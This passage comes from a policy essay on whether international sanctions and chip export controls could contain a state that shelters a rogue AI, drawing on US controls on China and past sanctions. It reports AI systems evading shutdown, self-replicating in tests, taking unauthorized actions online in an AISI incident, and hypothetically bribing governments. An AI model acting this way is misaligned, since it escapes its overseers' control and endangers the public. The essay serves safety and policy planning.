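Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the diversion that Epoch found in public allegations. In the larger one, the US Justice Department indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro for allegedly sending $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary that was passing them on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of these servers in China, during April and May 2025, but other passages suggest that at least half of the total arrived. Most of these allegations have yet to be tested in court.

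The second case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating. Epoch considered it possible that none of the missing 50,000 had gone to China.

The other American cases are much smaller. In one involving the company Hao Global, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Others cover about 1,600 H100s and 400 older chips.

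If most diversion runs through a few large companies, officials could find much of it by comparing what those companies bought with what they still hold. But the public cases may overstate this concentration, because 50,000 missing chips are easier to notice than a shipment of a few dozen. Investigators also tend to find diversion late. Epoch assumed a fairly high detection rate because catching one repeat offender exposes earlier deliveries, but by then the buyer has had those chips for months. The Commerce Department held up shipments to the intermediary in the Supermicro case long before the indictment became public.

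### Renting chips abroad

A company doesn't have to import a chip to use it. A Chinese developer can rent computing power in a Malaysian data center, train a model there over the internet and download the result. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian company ran Nvidia chips in the state of Johor for the Chinese technology group Alibaba (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

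Epoch's April 2026 estimate described renting of this kind as generally permitted, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose. Most of it therefore appeared to use a gap in the controls, and Epoch left it out of the smuggling total. The government has since taken a stricter view of some earlier arrangements, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

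Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. The opportunity arose in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system the Biden administration had issued that January. Quartz (2026) reported that some exporters may then have supplied Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without a license. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they had needed a license all along.

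The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, targets the renting of advanced chips. Suppliers now need a license to send these chips to any data center in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. The requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

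The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Regulators count data centers that share work over a network as one, so an operator can't get under the threshold by dividing a large customer among several buildings.

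Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The bureau said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", which could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower standing in the American export control system. These threats go beyond ordinary secondary sanctions on companies because they give governments a reason to act.

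The reported effects on Chinese developers are mostly forecasts so far. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing. Another developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for its next flagship model. One of the sources blamed this partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The new rule could delay the release into 2027.

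The rental market may have reacted sooner. The Business Times reported that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7 percent between the end of October and 24 November, from $7.72 to $7.19, and that Asian data centers were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. Lost Chinese business could explain the fall, but AI companies' shares were also dropping that month, so customers elsewhere may have cut back too.

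### How far other governments follow

The Netherlands and Japan joined the controls on chipmaking equipment, which matter most for China's own chip industry. The Dutch government has withheld a license to export ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019. In 2023, after American lobbying, both countries restricted more types of equipment. Neither named China in its new rules, which let them cooperate without openly taking sides. In 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the list of companies that Taiwanese exporters need a license to supply.

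South Korea's position is more awkward because Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China. The United States long gave those factories standing permission to import American equipment. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the companies must now seek a license every year. This gives Washington regular leverage over them, but it also gives them a reason to rely less on American equipment.

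Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want chips for their own large data centers. American officials restricted sales to them in 2023, partly over their ties to China, but in late 2025 allowed a leading company in each country to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The November rule restored the formal license requirement for their region. The two governments have followed Washington's conditions mainly to get the chips, so they would have less reason to cooperate if another country could supply comparable ones.

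Southeast Asia has the most to lose from the new rule. Data centers and cloud computing made up 123.5 billion ringgit (S$38.9 billion), or 35.2 percent, of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. An industry source in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's contracted future capacity "may not happen".

On 24 November, the day the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the Malaysian trade ministry nevertheless arranged for data centers to be told not to host or serve them. Across all industries, American investors accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of the approved investment, compared with about 38 billion from China. Malaysia also needs American licenses for new chips, so refusing to cooperate could have done it far more harm than losing seven customers. Malaysia is less certain to police the larger business of renting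 to Chinese companies, which its own law may not forbid.

*S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore is investigating Megaspeed under its own law and has offered to help American officials check how companies use chips there. Singapore has less at stake than its trade figures suggest. In CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026), the prime minister says that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore are shipped on elsewhere.

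No government in this group has openly refused to cooperate. The least steady member has been the United States itself.

| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Wider controls, covering more chips and countries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule issued | Tighter |
| April 2025 | License required for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules | Tighter |
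| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 restriction lifted | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some stronger chips | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licenses for remote access and five more countries | Tighter |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial on export licenses for chips such as Nvidia's H200. A seller can ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. The limit protects American buyers, but it also lets Nvidia's sales to China grow whenever its American sales do.

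Such reversals make it harder for allies to justify their own sacrifices. A Dutch minister who keeps ASML out of part of the Chinese market has to explain why Nvidia may sell there. Australian and Canadian farmers had a similar grievance in 1980 over Argentina's grain sales. Foreign companies also cannot plan around rules that may change within a year, and some will delay spending on compliance. But there is little sign that the reversals have driven any ally away, and allies have sometimes wanted looser rules. Morrison Foerster notes that the decision against the AI Diffusion Rule came amid protests from American partners as well as industry.

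Further changes are likely. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, and senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licenses for China (Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*; Introl). The Commerce Department also made the unusual announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, which suggests that the administration was not united behind it (Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

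### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Supporters of the controls can point to China's small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch's median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up a third of China's total and 3 percent of the world's at the end of 2025, which would put China's share at about 9 percent. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which argues for a complete ban on sales, puts Chinese chips at least one generation behind American ones. The head of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek has reportedly called the controls the main obstacle to Chinese progress. Buyers of smuggled chips also pay a large markup. In two cases that Epoch lists, chips worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price resold for $103 million, and chips worth $180 million resold for $230 million.

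Skeptics reply that Chinese companies have stayed competitive through four years of controls, often at much lower cost than their American rivals. Scarcity may have encouraged them to use chips more efficiently. Z.AI says its latest model, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times its size. The controls also give Chinese buyers a reason to support domestic chipmakers. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, which suggests it did not see foreign chips as indispensable.

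Both sides can be partly right, because computing power and the quality of the best model are different measures. A developer short of chips can still catch up by distilling a rival's model, but it will struggle to run many experiments or serve many customers. American companies' recent safeguards have made distillation harder while the November rule has threatened access to rented chips, so it will be difficult to attribute any slowdown in 2027 to either one. Even *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of at most nine months.

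Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. They seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China and probably delayed Chinese developers somewhat, but to have fallen well short of denying them advanced chips.

### Limits of the comparison

China is a great power with its own chip industry, a large pool of engineers and enough money to pay smugglers' prices. It can also withhold investment or raw materials to punish countries that side with the United States. A small state sheltering a rogue AI could do little of this, so the same controls might isolate it more effectively, but a great power sheltering one could resist them at least as well as China has.

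The chip controls also have no mandate from the UN Security Council, so Malaysia and Singapore have no duty under the UN Charter to apply them. They cooperate more because of American market power than out of respect for a common rule. A binding resolution would add a legal duty, but governments can ignore one, as the flights to Libya and the trucks from Pakistan showed.

The chip controls also have a different purpose. Washington wants to slow a competitor, and it has not named anything China could give up to have the controls lifted. Governments that trade with both countries may suspect they are being asked to protect an American commercial lead. They might work harder to contain an AI that threatened them too, if they believed the accusation. The standard of success would also be stricter. A nine-month delay is valuable in a race between companies, but a coalition that demanded a shutdown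 would have failed if the system were still running nine months later.

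## Whether a coalition could contain an AI haven

No government has yet sheltered a rogue AI. Tests of current AI systems give some direct evidence of what a rogue AI could do. The sanctions on Libya and the Taliban, and the chip controls, are analogies for how other governments might behave. How a much more capable AI and its host would act is conjecture.

### The scenario

Suppose a rogue AI is running in data centers inside one country. The government knows about it and could shut it down. Other governments demand that it do so, let inspectors confirm the shutdown, and account for any copies. It refuses, and a coalition tries to deny the country the following:

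| What the coalition denies | Who would have to cooperate | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Chipmakers, their governments, and resellers in dozens of countries | American chip controls on China |
| Rented computing abroad | Cloud companies and the states where they operate | The American remote-access rule of November 2026 |
| Money | Banks, payment companies and digital currency exchanges | The freeze on Taliban funds |
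| Network access | Neighboring states, cable owners and satellite operators | None that is close |

This scenario assumes that the AI has not already established itself elsewhere, because sanctions on one country could not contain it if it had. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organization RAND, examines three options for that harder case: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. None looked reliable. An internet shutdown would probably need many governments to agree quickly, and it would slow the AI's spread but not eradicate the AI.

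Disconnecting one country would be a smaller task, but every neighbor with a link to it would have to cut it. The country's people would lose the internet too, so the coalition would face demands for humanitarian exemptions at least as strong as the demands made for Libyan pilgrims.

Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, but thought they would probably be better wherever officials could identify specific targets. An incident in July 2026 shows how much local control helps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the live internet. Because AISI ran the systems itself, it was able to contain the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In an AI haven, the government has this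 control but refuses to use it.

Sanctions would pressure the host government, not the AI directly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions, legal liability and even force may stop working against an AI that has secured its own computing power or energy. Much therefore depends on why the government shelters the AI. If it does so for profit or military advantage, the coalition can try to make the losses outweigh the gains. If it has come to depend on the AI or fear it, persuasion will be harder. If it can no longer shut the system down, it cannot comply under any amount of pressure, although a shortage of chips would still limit what the AI could do.

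### Can AI systems copy and sustain themselves?

METR, which evaluates AI models, described "rogue replication" in 2024 as a distinct threat, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Researchers have since tested some of the abilities this would require.

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 tests of the skills a model would need to replicate itself. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 percent. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worst at the later ones, copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them. AISI thought they were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to do so without being prompted.

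A model that fails these component tasks probably cannot complete the full task, but AISI does not treat passing them as proof that it can.

More recent results are higher. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports lab tests in which models tried to set up working copies of an AI on deliberately weak targets. One family of models went from succeeding in 6 percent of attempts to succeeding in 81 percent in under a year. A small, freely downloadable model running on a single chip succeeded in 33 percent.

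Two broad reviews are more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) said an actual loss of control would require an AI to combine several abilities over a long period in real-world settings, which systems of the time could not do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies it assessed pointed in opposite directions.

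That rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that replication is unlikely. Uuk and colleagues assessed systems only up to mid-2025, so their review misses the sharp rise that followed. They also note that responsible researchers may never be able to run the most realistic tests. But they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favored striking positive results.

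The tests measure whether an AI could manage without help, but in a haven the host government would supply machines and electricity and keep other states' police away. The weaknesses AISI found would therefore matter less for whether the AI could keep running there than for whether it could spread to countries trying to stop it.

### The case that sanctions would fail

The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

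1. Sanctions coalitions erode within years.
2. Sanctions change a government's behavior slowly, if at all.
3. A haven needs only a few suppliers.
4. Its AI could reward governments that help it.
5. Sanctions alone would therefore fail to contain it.

The claims about erosion and speed rest on good evidence about other targets, so they apply to an AI haven only by analogy. The claim about suppliers is based partly on the current chip trade. The claim about rewards is conjecture. Each claim is open to a serious objection.

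### Would fear hold the coalition together?

Support for the Libyan flight ban faded within a few years, but the two suspects Libya was sheltering did not endanger most of the states that had to enforce it, whereas a rogue AI might endanger all of them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Its *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A government that believed this would have far more reason to keep chips from a haven than Ghana had to refuse a Libyan plane.

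History offers some support for the idea that a coalition could contain an AI haven. Abecassis, a MIRI researcher, points to former enemies that formed defensive coalitions against an urgent common threat. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits during the Cold War.

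Fear could also weaken the incentive to cheat. A state that feared a rogue AI might value a joint embargo more than the profit from breaking it, unlike the two exporters in the earlier example. It would also find it harder than a grain exporter would have in 1980 to dismiss one more shipment as insignificant, because that shipment might be decisive.

Governments must first agree that an AI haven puts them in danger, and an AI that has done no visible harm may not convince them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, but they admitted that the political will for it did not exist. Fear can also push governments apart. If a supplier expects someone else to sell to the haven anyway, refusing to sell would lose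 it the profit and make it no safer. A weak neighbor may decide it is safer to stay on good terms with the haven.

In its own work on states that stay outside the treaty, MIRI expects some erosion. It warns that reluctance to join could be "contagious" because companies that accept limits would have to compete with companies that do not. Small countries may also hesitate because monitoring outsiders costs them more relative to their economies.

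A coalition against an AI haven could therefore last longer than the one against Libya, but probably only if most governments were alarmed at the same time. If a rogue AI frightened the American and Chinese governments but seemed a remote threat to those of Indonesia or Kenya, the coalition would erode much as earlier ones did.

### Slow pressure and sudden reversals

Libya handed over its suspects seven years after the sanctions began, and the Taliban never handed over bin Laden. AI changes much faster than that. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models had already exceeded that trend. If that rate held for three years, about as long as governments applied the flight ban well, the tasks would become about 200 times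 longer.

This calculation shows only how long three years is in the development of the best AI models. A sheltered system without new chips might improve much more slowly. Meanwhile, the coalition's own AI systems and defenses could keep improving, so a slow campaign might still leave the haven weaker relative to everyone else.

Sanctions can also have an effect without persuading the host government, by keeping out chips the AI would need to run. And governments sometimes change course quickly, as Pakistan did when it accepted American demands within days of September 11. But that reversal followed a mass killing and a threat of war, so it offers little reassurance about containing a rogue AI, where the aim would be to act before a comparable disaster.

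Even a government that gave in might find it hard to prove that it had. When Libya handed over two suspects, officials could see them arrive in the Netherlands. Officials could also watch a data center being shut down, but they would still have to establish that no copy of the AI remained. That might take months of inspections and never produce certainty.

### A few suppliers and aging chips

The Taliban depended heavily on Pakistan, and North Korea now depends on China and Russia. Other states' participation in sanctions did little to cut off this support. By analogy, an AI haven might need only one willing hardware supplier and one neighbor that kept its network connected.

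Advanced chips are harder to replace than fuel or ammunition. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and its close allies acted together, an outside country would find it virtually impossible to make the most advanced AI hardware. Current evidence supports this, since China has far more resources than most possible havens and is still struggling to reproduce the chip supply chain. Chips also break down with use and become obsolete, so a haven's stock would become less useful every year.

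A haven cut off from new chips could still become able to train more capable models as its hardware ages, because better methods let developers do more with the same hardware. Suppose it starts with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and loses a tenth of what remains each year. After five years it has the equivalent of about 5,900. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued over those five years and the haven could use every improvement, its 5,900 chips could train a model that would have required about 1.4 million at the start.

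That is an extreme case. The haven would need skilled researchers and access to the new methods, and the draft treaty would ban much of the research that produces those methods. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, a single new design, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. Aging chips would probably leave a haven further behind its rivals, but its AI could still become more capable than it was when the sanctions started.

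The chips that already exist are another difficulty. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total. Their treaty would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents in any one cluster outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is about 41,000 times that limit.

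The 16-chip limit comes from a plan to stop anyone from secretly training a new and more dangerous AI, so it is not an estimate of how many chips would make a haven dangerous. A haven would be harder to contain in one respect, because its AI already exists and the host only has to keep it running. Scher and colleagues concede that governments facing such a system would have to control the use of trained models as well as training, which would take more intrusive measures than their draft contains.

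### What the AI could offer defectors

Sanctioned states have often paid governments to break with sanctions coalitions. The Soviet Union offered Argentina a premium for its grain, and Libya paid Gambia's overdue UN contributions. A capable AI could offer governments software, scientific work or advice, and could serve many of them at little extra cost. No one has seen an AI do this for a state that was sheltering it, so we can only guess how attractive such offers would be.

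The offer's value would depend on the alternatives. In late 2025, according to AISI, the best freely downloadable models were four to eight months behind the leading commercial ones. If a rogue AI was no better than the leading models when the sanctions began, other governments could probably get something comparable within a year without helping the haven. The coalition could speed this up by giving members access to supervised computing for approved uses, with technical help for poorer countries, as MIRI proposes.

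A government would also have to trust the work of a system that had escaped its developers' control. That might deter a cautious finance ministry more than a military commander who was losing a war.

The objection fails if the rogue AI is far ahead of every lawful system, because then only the haven could offer what that AI produces. It is also weak for governments that the coalition has cut off from AI. A state under separate sanctions, with no prospect of buying advanced chips, would have little to lose by accepting the haven's help.

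### Total leakage and the single transfer

Whether a coalition that lets some hardware through has failed depends on how the harm arises. Some harm grows with the amount of hardware that reaches the haven. If one copy of the AI needs eight chips, a haven with 10,000 chips can run 1,250 copies at once, and one with 1,000 chips can run 125. Against this kind of harm, sanctions that kept out 90 percent of the hardware would be a considerable success, even though the AI was still running.

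Other harm can come from a single transfer, such as a file containing a much more capable model, which the haven could copy as often as it liked. Suppose there are 100 attempts to deliver such a file, and the coalition has a 90 percent chance of stopping each one. On average ten get through, and at least one almost certainly does. To keep the chance of even one success below 10 percent, the coalition would need a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each attempt.

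The same reasoning applies to states. If each of *n* states has an independent chance *p* of allowing a critical transfer in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The figures below are invented to show how this works, since nobody has measured the real chances.

| States able to make the transfer | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one transfer in a year | Chance of at least one in five years |
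|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1% | 78% | More than 99.9% |
| 150 | 0.1% | 14% | 53% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 22% |

If each capable supplier has a 1 percent chance of making a critical transfer in a given year, at least one transfer is likely that year with 150 suppliers and fairly unlikely with ten. In a coalition of 150 members where only ten have what the haven needs, the other 140 add nothing directly to the risk, and recruiting another 20 states with nothing to supply would not reduce it. Sponsors might therefore do better to put their money and attention into inspecting the ten suppliers than into collecting signatures from everyone.

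The risk of a transfer depends on how careful each supplier is as well as how many there are. Ten careless suppliers with a 5 percent risk each are more likely to make a transfer than 150 very careful ones with a 0.1 percent risk each. Even ten fairly reliable suppliers leave a 39 percent chance of a transfer over five years, so a small group could provide some years of safety but would be a poor basis for permanent containment.

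The number of suppliers depends on what the haven needs. A handful of countries can make the most advanced chips, but dozens have some they could resell or rent out. If the haven needs a model that anyone can download, the number of suppliers is effectively unlimited and no coalition can withhold the model. Each state's 1 percent also covers all its companies and citizens, so a large country with thousands of resellers, however loyal its government, may be a much bigger risk than a small one with a single data center.

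### When defections are connected

The calculation assumes that states act independently, but the same event can tempt many of them. Suppose the coalition has a crisis of confidence in one year out of ten. In that year each state has a 10 percent chance of allowing a critical transfer, and in other years it has none. Each state's average risk is still 1 percent a year, but the chance of at least one transfer among 150 states in a given year falls from 78 percent to 10 percent. Among ten states it falls from about 10 percent to 6.5 percent.

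If each state's average risk stays the same, connected defections are therefore less dangerous in this respect than independent ones, because they concentrate the failures in fewer years. But in a crisis year, the coalition of 150 would average 15 transfers, which would be very bad if the harm grew with total leakage.

With contagion, one state's departure raises the risk from others. If states become more willing to sell only after someone else has made a critical transfer, contagion does not change the chance of that first transfer, which is enough to cause the harm. But a state with nothing to sell can leave publicly before any transfer and weaken suppliers' commitment. This is the best reason to care whether the 140 non-suppliers stay. If a series of such departures raised each of ten suppliers' yearly risk of making a transfer from 1 percent to 5 percent, the chance of at least one transfer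 that year would rise from about 10 percent to 40 percent.

### Open defiance and toleration of an AI haven

A government that openly refused to isolate a haven would need a public justification, most likely that the evidence was disputed. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players saw proper attribution of the attack as a key need for shaping other countries' responses. The exercise shows what the players thought they would need, not what foreign governments would accept, but the problem of disputed evidence seems real.

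A haven could say that the system was an ordinary national project under full control, and that its accusers wanted to cripple a competitor. If the accusers had intelligence they were unwilling to publish, other governments would have to choose between the haven's denial and secret evidence. The haven could also easily adapt Libya's complaint that the Security Council had punished the country before any court heard the case.

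Unequal access to AI could provide another justification. Under the draft treaty, only the United States and China would sit on the governing council at first, although others could join later. Countries that had struggled to buy chips might see an embargo on the haven as an attempt by the two powers to protect their lead. That view would be unfair if the AI really was out of control, but it could still be popular.

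Sponsors could weaken both arguments by letting an independent technical body examine the evidence and by sharing the benefits of lawful AI. These steps would not keep every member in the coalition. Some African presidents kept flying to Tripoli even after the United States and Britain offered the neutral trial their organization had asked for.

Governments could tolerate sanctions violations without publicly defending them, as long as the trade was profitable and monitoring was weak. Suppose a dealer makes $50 million from a forbidden shipment and faces a 25 percent chance of a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $25 million, so the shipment is still worth making. The dealer's government may gain investment and tax revenue from the business and have little wish to look closely. Renting out computing power is even easier to overlook, since a regulator cannot tell what a data center's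 customers are running by looking at the buildings.

Toleration is probably a greater danger than open defiance where a single transfer could be decisive. One tolerant supplier would be enough, and the coalition may not learn of the transfer until long afterward. Few governments would want to be seen helping a rogue AI, so open defiance would probably come mainly from those that doubted the danger or resented the sponsors. Defiance would weaken containment mostly indirectly, by making suppliers less willing to bear the cost of enforcement.

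### What sanctions could still achieve

Sanctions could keep the AI smaller even if they could not shut it down. With fewer chips, it could run fewer copies at once and would have less capacity to train a successor. The experience with China suggests that export controls can make computing scarce and expensive without cutting it off. A poorer haven might suffer more, although the comparison with China is only an analogy.

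Sanctions could also give the coalition something to bargain with. Libya would not send its suspects to Scotland but eventually accepted a trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands. A haven might refuse American inspectors and accept neutral ones, or agree to a shutdown in return for lawful computing and a promise not to prosecute its officials. Partial compliance would also be worth more than it was with Libya. A suspect cannot be surrendered in part, but a government can close half its data centers or disconnect them from the internet while talks continue. The coalition would have to keep such a step from replacing the shutdown.

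Delay is useful only if governments use the time to act. They could search for copies of the AI in other countries, repair vulnerable computer systems and agree on what to do if the sanctions failed. If they spent the time arguing about whether the AI was dangerous, the haven would benefit from the delay as much as they did.

Few people who have planned for such a case expect sanctions alone to be enough. MIRI's proposal starts with sanctions, then moves to cyber interference, and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. A state sheltering a rogue AI could provoke the same response, though it is not quite the case they describe.

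A credible threat of force might make sanctions more effective, as the American threat did with Pakistan. It might also break up the coalition, because a country willing to withhold chips may not be willing to support an attack. The threat could be too dangerous to carry out against a nuclear-armed haven. If that haven were also a permanent member of the Security Council, it could veto any UN sanctions, and the coalition would have to be voluntary.

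### When sanctions would have to work

Chip controls help most before the haven has many chips. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving existing chips in use could let a determined state move quickly and give others little time to respond. Once the AI or a more capable model has reached a second country, isolating the first achieves much less.

Existing institutions are too slow to contain an AI haven. The September 11 attacks happened before the UN had set up its field team for the Taliban sanctions. The American rule on remote access gave data centers that already served Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a license, which is reasonable for ordinary business but very long when dealing with a rogue AI. When the chatbot Grok produced sexualized fake images, Indonesia banned it and regulators elsewhere made their own demands, but none could compel action abroad. Just Security, an online journal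 of law and security, concluded that there were no channels for a rapid, coordinated international response to AI harms.

Vermeer considers it essential to plan before a crisis. For sanctions, this would mean deciding in advance who examines the evidence, what finding triggers the sanctions, and which companies must stop deliveries the same day. Governments could also agree beforehand on exemptions that let hospitals and food suppliers in the haven keep using payment and communication services.

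Automatic measures could cut off an innocent country after a false alarm, and one such mistake would make the next accusation harder to believe. The coalition could reduce the damage by starting with steps that are easy to reverse, such as holding chip shipments for 30 days while inspectors investigate. The delay would do relatively little harm to an innocent country, and if the suspicion was correct, the chips would still be outside the haven.
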